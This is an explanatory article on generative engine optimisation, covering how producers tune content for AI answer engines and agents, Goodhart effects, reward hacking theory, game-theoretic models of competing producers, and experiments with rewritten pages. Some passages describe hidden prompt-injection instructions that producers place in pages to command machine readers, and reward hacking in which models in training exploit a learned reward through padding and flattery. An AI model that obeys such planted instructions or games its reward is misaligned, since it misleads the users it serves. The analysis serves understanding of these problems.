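# Manipulation and reward hacking in content written for AI agents

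## Machine readers and the producers who write for them

People now leave much of their reading to AI systems. An assistant reads a few pages about lawn treatments and suggests two. A shopping agent compares listings and pays for one. A large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue and respond to text) sorts job applications before anyone opens them. Each of these is a *machine reader*, an AI system that reads content made by others and ranks, cites, recommends, buys or acts on it for a user. A *producer* is whoever writes or controls the content and gains when the machine reader selects it, such as a seller, a publisher, a tool maker, a manuscript's author or a job applicant.

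Producers have written for machines almost since the first search engines, using search engine optimisation (SEO) to make their web pages rank higher in search results. With a search engine, the person still does most of the choosing from a list of results, but a machine reader does much of it for them. Microsoft's *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* describes agents that browse in the user's place and act "more as retrievers".

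Writing for such systems is usually called generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means changing content so that AI-generated answers show, cite or recommend it more often. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues coined the term in *GEO* (2023), where a "generative engine" is a search engine joined to a language model that writes the answer. Other names include answer engine optimisation (AEO), large language model optimisation and AI SEO, and usage varies even within one company. Microsoft's search arm uses the term GEO. Its advertising arm treats AEO and GEO as separate and uses AEO only for agents and assistants, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Releases Guide To AEO & GEO* (2026). Google says that ordinary SEO still works and that many of the "hacks" sold under the newer names have no effect on its search.

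### From a question to a choice

Aggarwal and colleagues describe a generative engine as a chain of models around a search engine. One model breaks the user's question into simpler queries. The search engine returns ranked sources, a second model summarises each one, and a third writes a response with citations. Real systems drop or merge some of these steps. In their experiments, the researchers skipped the summaries and gave one model the top five Google results. An agent adds a final step, in which it takes an action. A producer can influence each stage in a different way, and can see more of what happened at some stages than at others.

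**Searching.** The machine rarely searches for exactly what the user typed. Google (2026) calls this step "query fan-out" in the guide for site owners it announced in May. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds may set off separate searches for the best herbicides, for removal without chemicals and for prevention. Producers can't see these queries, but they can publish pages that answer them. They may be tempted to write a page for every conceivable variant, which Google treats as spam when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. Producers learn only some of the phrases used, and only afterwards. The dashboard in Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview*, from February 2026, lists a sample of the phrases the system used to retrieve content it then cited.

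**Retrieving candidates.** At this stage, the producer controls access. Google must have indexed the page and be able to show a snippet of it, and the site must be included in Google's AI features. Producers can also restrict access. Search Engine Journal reports that one Bing page setting keeps content out of the answers of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and another limits Copilot to the address, title and snippet. A producer can check most of this directly because a page is either eligible or not.

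The **ranker** is the model or system step that orders competing items. There are often two, because the search engine orders the pages and the language model then relies on some of the retrieved pages more than others. Producers can change wording, structure, the evidence they offer, links from other sites and what third parties write about them, but they don't see the ranker's weights. Microsoft says its citation counts don't indicate a page's ranking or its role in an answer.

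When a machine reader writes an answer, a source's prominence depends on how much of the answer relies on it. Prominence in a machine reader's ranking or answer is called *visibility*, and it has no single agreed measure. The simplest one in Aggarwal and colleagues' work is the share of the answer's words that are in sentences citing the page. If 30 words of a 100-word answer are in sentences that cite only one page, that page's visibility is 0.3. If those sentences also cite a second page, each page gets 0.15. Another version gives words exponentially less weight the later they appear, on the reasoning that people read the top of an answer. Bing's guidelines of February 2026 advise producers to state facts directly, name things consistently, keep each page to one topic and put the essentials near the top.

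Feedback at this stage has improved. In June 2026, Microsoft's *New AI Visibility Insights in Bing Webmaster Tools* introduced "Citation Share", the percentage of citations shown for a query that go to a given site. A site with 12 of 60 citations has a 20% share. A second feature overlays data from an earlier period on current data, which gives producers something close to a before-and-after test of an edit. It is a poor test because, as Microsoft warns, models, rivals' pages and demand also change in the meantime. The tool does not name the rival sites.

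**Acting.** An agent that books or buys may work from screenshots, the page's underlying code or the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that screen readers also use. Producers influence it through labels, product data and, for software tools, the description of what the tool does. The feedback they get is a sale, a booking or a call to the tool. Producers care about this signal most, but it doesn't show why the agent acted.

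Producers can also ask the assistant a likely question themselves and read the answer. Google's spam policies forbid automated querying of its search for rank-checking, but a person can learn a lot by typing in questions by hand. This is *black-box* access, in which the producer sees only inputs and outputs. *White-box* access includes a model's internal weights. Anyone can download the weights of a freely released model, but hardly anyone outside the company has access to those of a leading commercial one.

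### Three quantities that can come apart

The *user's interest* is what the person would want if fully informed, such as a washing machine that lasts or an article that is correct. The machine reader cannot observe this when it chooses, so it selects by a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for what the user wants. The *producer's payoff* is what the producer gains from being selected, minus the resources spent to achieve it. In Aggarwal and colleagues' formal statement, the website's owner maximises its own visibility in the response, while the engine maximises a function that combines each source's visibility with its relevance to the query. The engine has to estimate relevance, and the user's interest enters the two expressions only through that estimate.

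A small invented example shows how this matters. Suppose a ranker computes

Score = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × polish,

where quality is how well the product does its job and polish is how well the listing presents it. A point of quality costs a seller 5 hours of work and a point of polish costs 1 hour. Seller A has quality 8 and polish 4 and scores 6.8. Seller B, with quality 6 and polish 5, scores 5.7. A comes first, which suits a user who cares only about quality.

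B has five hours to spend. On quality they buy one point and bring the score to 6.4, still behind A. On polish they buy five points, the score goes to 7.2, and B takes first place. A user who accepts the top listing now gets a 6 where before they got an 8, although B has told no lies and its product is exactly as good as it was. An hour of polish adds 0.3 to the score; an hour of quality adds 0.14. The ranker gives quality more than twice the weight of polish, and B still does better to spend the time on polish, because the weights take no account of what each thing costs to improve. Cutting the weight on polish to 0.2 would leave polish the better buy (0.2 against 0.16 an hour), although five hours would no longer carry B past A. Only below one sixth does quality become the better use of B's time. (A can respond, of course. What happens then belongs to the theory of competition among producers.)

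The example assumes that polish is worth nothing to the user, but clear writing has some value. If the user gives polish a weight of *v* and quality a weight of 1 − *v*, B's new listing is worth 6 + 4*v* to them and A's is worth 8 − 4*v*, so B is the better choice once *v* exceeds one quarter. Much of the disagreement over GEO is about how large *v* is.

### Goodhart effects

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a *Goodhart effect* as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, a "regulator" has a goal G but can see only a metric M, and admits whatever scores above some threshold. A machine reader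 can take the regulator's place, with the threshold being the score that content needs to appear in its answer. The paper distinguishes four variants of the effect.

*Regressional* Goodhart can occur without any misbehaviour. If the score is quality plus random error, then selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal spread, an item that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact metric, but its severity depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do only mild damage. Errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than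 the goal's can make score and goal negatively correlated among the top scorers, which is bad for any system that shows people only the top few.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a measure produces values so extreme that the measure's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a ranker may have learned from ordinary pages that those with a few statistics tend to be better, but that pattern is not a reliable guide to the quality of a page with sixty.

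*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Length may predict quality because informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer doesn't improve it.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with different goals, and it is the variant that fits producers. It is less a separate statistical mechanism than a case of the second party triggering the other three variants for its own ends. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal version, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's own goal. The agent then finds and changes another cause of the metric, which the regulator left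 out because it used not to vary. In the example, that cause is polish. The fit is imperfect because the operator of a machine reader seldom means to offer a bounty, but sending customers to whoever scores highest has the same effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial effects aside on the ground that the models in its experiments were too weak to act strategically, an assumption that doesn't hold for a firm with a marketing department.

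### Reward hacking, inside training and outside it

A neighbouring idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) by trying things and collecting numerical reward. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the specified reward in a way that misses its purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of available policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

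J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if at least one change in behavior increases it while decreasing the true reward. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen isn't hackable, because it produces some ties but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

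Whether a score can be hacked depends on which options are available. If A has quality 8 and polish 4, and B has quality 6 and polish 5, the score and quality rank them in the same order. Adding B's polished listing (quality 6, polish 10) makes the two rankings disagree. A ranker can therefore look sound on every existing page and still be hackable by pages nobody has written yet. Skalse and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. For finite sets of policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds in correcting the theorem. These proofs rely on the way reward adds up over the actions a policy takes, so they do not fully apply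 to a language model's judgement of a web page. The toy score has a similar weakness, since raising polish by 1 while cutting quality by 0.3 still raises the score by 0.09.

A score can be hackable for years without causing harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of hacking that requires harm, in which a policy optimised for the proxy earns less *true* reward than a baseline policy did. If the baseline is the choice the ranker made before anyone optimised, B hacks the score when it overtakes A, because the quality the user gets drops from 8 to 6. If B had instead polished its content to overtake a seller of quality 5, the user would have gained, so the definition would not count it as hacking.

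All of this theory was developed around training, and producers are in a different situation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys what goes wrong when a developer trains a language model against a learned reward. The model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well, including padding and flattery. In that case the model exploits its own reward, whereas a producer is a third party who changes a machine reader's inputs until its output changes. The reader's weights stay fixed while it reads, and it receives no reward.

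Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps a model in training close to a reference version of itself, but no operator can impose one on a stranger's web page. But a producer has only a dashboard and some sales figures to learn from, whereas the training process gets a score for each answer it evaluates. The producer's target also stays fixed only until operators update their models and filters, and then the producer starts again. Writing for machine readers and training a model become the same activity when someone trains a writer model against a machine audience. Calling an outside producer a reward hacker stretches the term, though the inequality above describes what the producer does well enough.

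### Where helpful optimisation ends

Search engine operators, starting with Bing, have begun to write rules against content that manipulates AI systems. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reports that in July 2024 Bing banned page content that attempts prompt injection, an attack that disguises commands to a language model as ordinary input. Content that breaks the rule can be demoted or delisted. Bing's 2026 guidelines gave prompt injection its own section and added a rule against "artificially engineered language" meant to trigger citations. In May 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses.

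Several of Google's rules depend on whether someone made a page *primarily* to manipulate rankings. Outsiders can't see a page's purpose, and most commercial writing has more than one. It is easier to check whether the text is true, whether people can see it, and whether it would help an informed reader, meaning someone who knows the subject well enough that tone alone won't sway them.

| Change to a page | True? | Visible to people? | Helps an informed reader? |
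|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an outdated price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add a real statistic and its source | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Same facts in a more authoritative tone | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Repeat search phrases over and over | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Add an invented customer review | No | Yes | No |
| Describe an image for screen readers | Yes | Only through a screen reader | Yes |
| Hide an instruction to the machine | Does not apply | No | No |

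A *hidden instruction*, in the last row, is text placed in content to command the machine reader, usually out of human readers' sight. It is a form of prompt injection, and hardly anyone defends it. The dispute is about *rewriting*, which changes the style or substance of readable text without giving the machine a command. The visibility test also requires judgment. Google bans white text on a white background but allows text that only a screen reader picks up, provided it is meant to improve the experience of screen reader users.

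Operators give conflicting advice on rewriting. Microsoft recommends clear headings, tables and question-and-answer sections because they make content easier for AI systems to cite. Google tells site owners that they don't need to break content into pieces or write in any special way for AI search. Both may be right about their own products, but Google has an obvious interest in discouraging producers from tuning pages to its ranker, so its assurance is weak evidence that tuning fails. Experiments with rewritten pages provide more direct evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues side with producers, presenting GEO as a way for small sites to regain some control when they lose visits to engines that answer users directly. The techniques they tested range from improvements such as simpler language to keyword stuffing.

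That defence is partly right. A good product with an unclear description loses to a worse one with a clear description, and fixing the description helps everybody except the worse seller. But all three tests examine one page at a time. B's polished listing passes because it is true, anyone can read it, and an informed reader may well find it clearer than the old one. The user's loss is visible only when B's listing is compared with A's, which offers the better product but now ranks second.

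## What theory predicts when producers compete for a machine's choice

Seller B took first place by spending five hours on polish, while Seller A did nothing. Theorists have studied what happens next, first for loan applicants and web search and more recently for AI answers. The simplest models have one producer facing a published rule.

### Responding to a known rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a rule *f* that returns 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Contestant starts with features *x*, can change them to *z* at a cost *c*(*x*, *z*), and picks the *z* that maximises

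f(z) − c(x, z).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected producer makes the lowest-cost change that gets it accepted, if that cost is below 2. A producer the rule already accepts changes nothing. The Jury wants its verdicts to match the truth about the original *x*.

Their example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success, but books are cheap, and parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads. To use invented numbers, suppose a book costs 0.02, parents will spend up to 2 to get their child in, and the school wants children from homes with more than 200 books. If the bar is 200, every home with more than 100 books buys enough to get in. If the bar is 300, only homes with more than 200 do, so the school admits the children it wants. But a family that already has 250 books must now buy 50 more that it won't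 read. Similarly, a ranker that expects polish and marks everyone down for it forces a good seller with a plain listing to add polish. The right bar also depends on the price of books. At half the price it has to rise to 400, and if books are free, no bar can separate the homes.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a near-optimal rule when costs have roughly this form, where each state is assigned a number and the producer's cost of moving between two states is the difference between their numbers. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Hardt and colleagues don't regard secrecy as a lasting defence, because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

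In this model every change is gaming, because the truth about a producer is fixed. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allow some effort to bring real improvement. For example, a teacher might see a student's test and homework scores. An hour of study adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 points to that score alone. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the two count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the average and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5, so the student studies, even though cheating raises either individual score faster.

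Whether a grading scheme can get the student to do nothing but study depends on how long it takes to fake an hour of study. Here, faking takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying, which is longer than studying. If study added only 1 point to each score, faking would take 40 minutes in total, and no scheme that rewards higher scores could get the student to only study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such scheme can bring about a given mix of effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

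In the two-seller example, the ranker scored quality directly and could encourage it by changing the weights. A machine reader has to infer the washing machine's quality from the listing. Suppose an hour of engineering adds 0.2 to the inferred quality and an hour of rewriting the listing adds 0.3. Sellers will then rewrite, whatever weight the ranker gives inferred quality. To encourage engineering, the ranker needs another feature that engineering improves and rewriting can't, such as the rate at which buyers return the product. Kleinberg and Raghavan make a similar point about restaurants on a review site. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both good reviews and check-ins.

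### A ranker that retrains on what it caused

Operators also update their rankers, partly on data that earlier versions helped to create. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this loop. Write θ for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise once a model with those settings is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point Z. A *performatively stable point* satisfies

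θ_PS = argmin over θ of the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

If the operator retrains a stable model on the data it brought about, the result is the same model. The *performative optimum* instead minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) with Z drawn from D(θ), so it accounts for the data each alternative model would bring about. The two generally differ, because a stable ranker is the best one for the pages that now exist, but a different ranker might have led producers to write better pages. Strategic classification is a special case, in which the Jury's best rule is the performative optimum.

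A stable point need not exist. Suppose statistics on a page indicate careful work as long as nobody adds them to please a ranker. Once the ranker gives them enough weight, everyone adds them and they no longer indicate anything. Retraining then removes that weight, producers stop adding statistics to please the ranker, and the signal becomes informative again. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a model predicts a number that turns out to be 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. With repeated retraining, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The optimal prediction is one half, but retraining from there would immediately move the model away from it.

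They also prove that retraining converges under certain conditions. Let ε measure how far the data move when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves upward around its best point, and β how much the slope of the loss responds to changes in the model or the data. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. With ε = 0.1 and β/γ = 5, for example, every round at least halves it. Retraining therefore works when producers react mildly but can fail when they react strongly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that when reactions are strong, even finding a stable point is intractable in general. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing a model at random from a mixture for each prediction, because the mixture can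 be stable on average even where no single model is.

### The two sellers, continued

So far, no producer has had to consider what another would do. Suppose sellers A (quality 8, polish 4) and B (quality 6, polish 5) from the earlier example can each either raise their polish to 10, which takes A six hours and B five, or do nothing. First place is worth 20 hours of work to either seller, and second place is worth nothing. If B polishes and A responds by doing the same, A scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.6 against B's 7.2. This restores the original ranking, after the two sellers have spent a total of 11 hours on polishing.

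| Payoff to A, payoff to B | B does nothing | B polishes |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 20, 0 | 0, 15 |
| A polishes | 14, 0 | 14, −5 |

For any prize above six hours, this game has no *pure Nash equilibrium*, which is a pair of choices that neither seller could improve on by changing alone. When neither polishes, B can gain 15 by polishing. A can then gain 14 by polishing too. B now comes second whether it polishes or not, so it does better to stop and save five hours. Once B's listing is plain again, A can stop polishing, save six hours and still come first, which returns both sellers to where they started.

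The sellers can reach an equilibrium by randomising. A polishes three times in four and B three times in ten, which makes each indifferent between its two options. B comes first 7.5% of the time, and the user then gets the worse product. Together the sellers spend six hours on average, and this total is the same for any prize larger than six. A bears the whole loss, with an expected payoff of 14 instead of 20, while B's expected payoff is zero.

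This analysis assumes that sellers decide each season whether to polish their listings, because the listings need new work every season. If polish is permanent, seller B will never start polishing if it expects seller A to respond.

Now make the sellers identical, with a prize of 20 that they split on a tie and a polishing cost of 5.

| Payoff to first seller, payoff to second | Second does nothing | Second polishes |
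|---|---|---|
| First does nothing | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| First polishes | 15, 0 | 5, 5 |

A seller earns more by polishing whatever the rival does. It gets 15 instead of 10 if the rival's listing is plain, and 5 instead of 0 if the rival's is polished. So both polish, they tie as before, and each earns 5 instead of 10. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Unlike the game between A and B, it has a stable outcome, but both sellers would earn more if neither polished. The dilemma holds whenever polishing costs less than half the prize. Adding sellers makes it worse. With four, each gets 5 of the prize and spends 5 on polishing, which leaves nothing. Experimenters have since looked for this payoff pattern on live assistants. Users lose nothing here, because the products are the same, and they gain if polish makes the listings easier to understand.

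### Competitive search

Search researchers have analysed a version of this contest in which producers can make many different edits. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) reviews this research. Work by Ben Basat and colleagues in 2015 and 2017 showed that always putting the document most likely to be relevant first can leave people worse off overall, and that some randomness in the ranking can help. Ben-Porat, Tennenholtz and others then studied producers who choose among a fixed list of topics, and asked whether they ever stop adjusting. In 2022, Kurland and Tennenholtz argued that designers should judge a ranking function by how it changes the body of documents over time as well as by the relevance of today's results.

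Madmon and colleagues represent documents and the user's need as points in a continuous space. Each producer starts with a document it would prefer not to change. The producer's payoff is its chance of ranking first, minus λ times the distance between that initial document and the one it publishes. This is the same as *f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*), except that *f* now also depends on what rivals publish.

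If the closest document gets the whole reward, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose two producers start at 0 and the user's need is at 1, with squared distances and λ = 1. If both stay at 0, they tie and get 0.5 each, but either could move to 0.1, win outright and get 0.99. If both move to 1, each gets −0.5 and would do better by returning to 0. If one is at 1 and the other at 0, the one at 1 can move back to 0.5, still win, and raise its payoff from 0 to 0.75. The proof also rules out every position in between.

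In simulations, the competition between the two producers mostly ran in cycles. Each revised its document to match the user's need slightly better than the other's, until one gave up and went back to its initial document. The winner then let its document match the need less closely, as far as it could without losing the lead. The loser noticed and began competing again. Users got excellent documents at the peak of each cycle and much worse ones after the producers retreated.

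The paper proposes two gentler rules. Under the *softmax* rule, exposure is shared in proportion to e^(−β × distance), so a slightly better document gets slightly more of it. (This β sets how steeply exposure rewards closeness.) A constructed example still cycles, but every simulation converged. Under the *linear* rule, a producer's exposure rises in a straight line with its lead over the rivals' average, and convergence is certain. With squared distances, each producer even has one best document regardless of what the others do:

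best document = (user's need + λn × initial document) / (1 + λn),

where *n* is the number of producers. With λ = 0.5 and two producers, each moves halfway to what the user needs. With ten, each moves only a sixth of the way. The rule buys its calm by giving producers less reason to move, and the reason shrinks as the field grows. Softmax doesn't have this limit. With β at 5 or 10, it served users better over time than winner-takes-all, at the producers' expense.

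In this model, the ranker measures closeness to the user's need, which is also what the user wants, so producers can't gain by making their content look better than it is. The cycling therefore comes from rivalry between producers rather than from a Goodhart effect, and it would affect a machine reader even if its proxy score were perfect.

### Models of generative search

An AI answer adds a complication, because the documents being judged also help to write the standard. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, represent the answer as a point:

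answer = α × (average of the *k* documents closest to the question) + (1 − α) × (what the model would have said anyway).

Producers earn citations by having pages close to the answer. When a producer edits its page to move it closer to the answer, the edit also moves the answer closer to the page. Winner-takes-all citation may again have no equilibrium, and softmax can again cycle. The guarantee for the linear rule holds only if the answer draws on all *n* documents. Most AI search retrieves a subset first, and in some cases the producers' adjustments then never end. An edit can move a document into or out of the retrieved set, which changes the payoffs abruptly.

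In simulations with five producers, softmax and linear citation always settled when the system used every document, and winner-takes-all hardly ever did. Yet winner-takes-all gave users more relevant answers and citations in most settings. For answers, the exception was when the model relied on the documents alone (α = 1). These results seem to conflict with the earlier argument for stability. One possible reason is that the main comparison sets softmax's β to 1, which is a weak incentive because a perfect document gets at most 2.7 times the exposure of the worst possible one. Madmon and colleagues found softmax's advantage at β values of 5 and 10. But Dekel and colleagues report that their findings held when they varied β, so the moving target may matter as well.

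Raising α, the weight of the documents in the answer, made answers less relevant but citations more relevant, and producers changed their pages less. An operator can't get the best of all these outcomes at once, and the best rule depends on how much producers' welfare counts. Different rules also suit different products. An agent that buys one washing machine is close to winner-takes-all, while an answer with six citations spreads exposure across its sources. If the theory carries over, producers should take longest to settle on a stable strategy in shopping.

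### Creators with different audiences

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models creators who choose the genre and quality of their content. The system shows each user the item with the highest predicted value for them, and a creator's profit is the number of users won minus a production cost. No pure equilibrium exists, because either of two tied creators could win all the users they were splitting by making slightly better content. However, an equilibrium in which creators randomise always exists.

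With one user and two creators whose cost equals quality, each creator picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. On average each spends half of what the user is worth, so together they make no profit. The four identical sellers also put in hours worth their whole prize, but those hours went into polish, while the creators' money went into quality, which the user enjoys. How bad competition is for users therefore depends on what the ranker rewards.

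Creators can avoid the zero-profit result if audiences differ. Suppose two equal groups of users have tastes separated by an angle θ, and production cost rises as quality (measured by Euclidean length) to the power β. Creators all make the same genre if β is at most 2/(1 − cos θ), and spread over several genres if it is higher. The threshold is 2 for groups with nothing in common (θ = 90°) and 4 for groups separated by 60°. Spreading out reduces competition within each genre and allows profits. If a machine reader applies one taste to everybody, creators all compete in a single genre and lose this way of making a profit.

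### Claims that cost nothing

In every model so far, producers must spend effort or money to change what the ranker sees. But a producer can type "lasts fifteen years" as easily as "lasts ten". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) contains the founding model of such claims, which economists call *cheap talk*. In its standard example, a sender knows a true value *m*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants that number to equal *m*, the sender wants it to equal *m* + *b*, and each loses the square of the distance between the number picked and the one they wanted. The receiver knows the bias *b*.

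If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would add *b* to each of them, so the sender can report honestly only in coarse grades. With *b* = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two grades that meet at 0.3. The receiver picks 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high". A sender with *m* = 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the grades. Senders with *m* below 0.3 prefer "low" and those above prefer "high", so none of them gains by lying. In general, the number of grades is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

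| Bias *b* | Most grades possible | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

At a bias of a quarter, the receiver learns nothing and may as well guess 0.5 every time.

The sender in the cheap-talk model wants a modest exaggeration, but a seller usually wants first place whether or not its product deserves it. If one free claim earned a better position than another, every seller would make it, and it would no longer distinguish good products from bad ones. Claims become informative again when a false one costs more than a true one, because of returns, lawsuits or independent tests. Cheap talk is the case of strategic classification in which gaming the classifier costs nothing.

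The receiver in this theory knows to discount what it reads, but a language model may not. Credulity isn't always a mistake. At *b* = 0.1, a receiver who took exact figures at face value would be off by about 0.1 each time, for a squared error of 0.01, less than a third of the sceptical receiver's. But this holds only when senders exaggerate a little, and a seller who wants to be chosen regardless of quality would tell a credulous reader that everything is perfect.

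### Assumptions that fail for language-model rankers

Most of these results assume that producers know the rule the machine uses to choose. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) states this assumption and notes that producers who don't know the rule would be playing a different kind of game. Real producers have to rely on a dashboard and some guesswork. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the work on effort to people who may misunderstand both the rule and what causes what. For search, *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) recounts an older result that producers who don't know what the ranker scores highest can limit their worst-case regret by copying documents that ranked first before. This suggests that pages written for machine readers would grow more alike even if no producer works out the rule.

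The rule may not be a fixed function of the documents either. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, shuffled the same candidates and had a language model rank them again. In several subject areas the orders agreed at only about 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical. Noise like this could have a calming effect, since it blurs winner-takes-all into something closer to softmax. (Their simulated creators don't plan ahead or anticipate rivals, and the ranker never changes, so the work doesn't test the equilibrium predictions.)

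Other assumptions are there for convenience. An average of five points can't represent a language model that quotes one source and ignores four. The convergence theorem for retraining requires a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum. Large neural networks don't have such a loss, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, though retraining might still settle. The search models give each producer one document, but a real producer can publish hundreds.

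Language models have made rewriting quick and easy. If polishing takes five minutes instead of five hours, the sellers in the prisoner's dilemma waste almost no work. But the bar in the school example has to rise as books get cheaper, and once anyone can produce a style without effort, readers soon learn as little from it as from a claim that takes no effort to make. On this account, easier rewriting should lead to less wasted work but worse choices.

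None of these models covers hidden instructions, because each assumes that the operator sets the rule and producers can only respond to it. A language model reads its operator's instructions and the producer's page in the same stream of text, so a producer can use the page to try to change *f* itself. A producer who succeeds doesn't need to compete on quality or polish.

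## Experiments with rewritten pages and product listings

A producer who avoids hidden instructions can still rewrite the visible text. To measure the effect, researchers usually fix a question and a set of candidate documents, have a language model answer the question or rank the candidates, and record how prominent one document is in the result. They then rewrite that document, leave its rivals unchanged, and run the model again. Any difference comes from the rewrite or from the model's randomness, which averages out over enough questions. The rewrites in these experiments read as ordinary prose, unlike the character strings that automated attacks tune against a model and that filters try to detect.

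### The first measurements

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 questions, about 80% of them requests for information, and kept 1,000 for testing. Each question came with the text of the top five Google results, which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 used to write an answer. For each question, the researchers picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways. Four of the rewrites added either statistics, quotations, citations of sources or search keywords. The other five changed the style, making the text more authoritative, fluent, simple or technical, or its vocabulary more unusual.

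The main measure was the page's share of the answer's words, with later words counting for less. Each answer drew on five pages, and an unedited page averaged 19.3%, close to an equal share. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms. The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" is based on results like this one. Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. Another measure used an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores or classifies text, to rate each citation on seven aspects, including relevance, uniqueness and how likely a user was to click. Quotations improved that score by 28%. On Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, quotations raised the share of words from 24.1% to 29.1%.

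We can't tell from these gains whether the pages got better. In the paper's example of an added statistic, the rewriting model gave a page about robots at work an unsourced claim of a "staggering 70% increase" in their use over the last decade. The page became 65.5% more visible. If the figure is true, an informed reader may welcome it, but if the model made it up, the answer now relies more on a page that has become less accurate.

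Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When every page cited more sources, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the page ranked first lost 30%. They present this as good news for small sites, which lack the links and reputation that search engines reward. But a fifth-ranked page starts with little visibility, so a few extra words in the answer produce a large percentage gain. Whether users benefit also depends on how good Google's ranking was. If the top page was the best source, the rewriting moved the answer away from it.

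### A broader test with smaller effects

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting on more than 1,900 queries in six domains. Three domains involve recommending products (retail goods, video games and books) and three involve answering questions (on the web, news and debates). The study used eight styles from the earlier work and added two new methods. One combines the styles into a single general improvement, and the other puts a short structured summary at the top of the document to guide the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did all the rewriting, and both it and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote answers. The study measured how many places earlier the model cited a document after it was rewritten.

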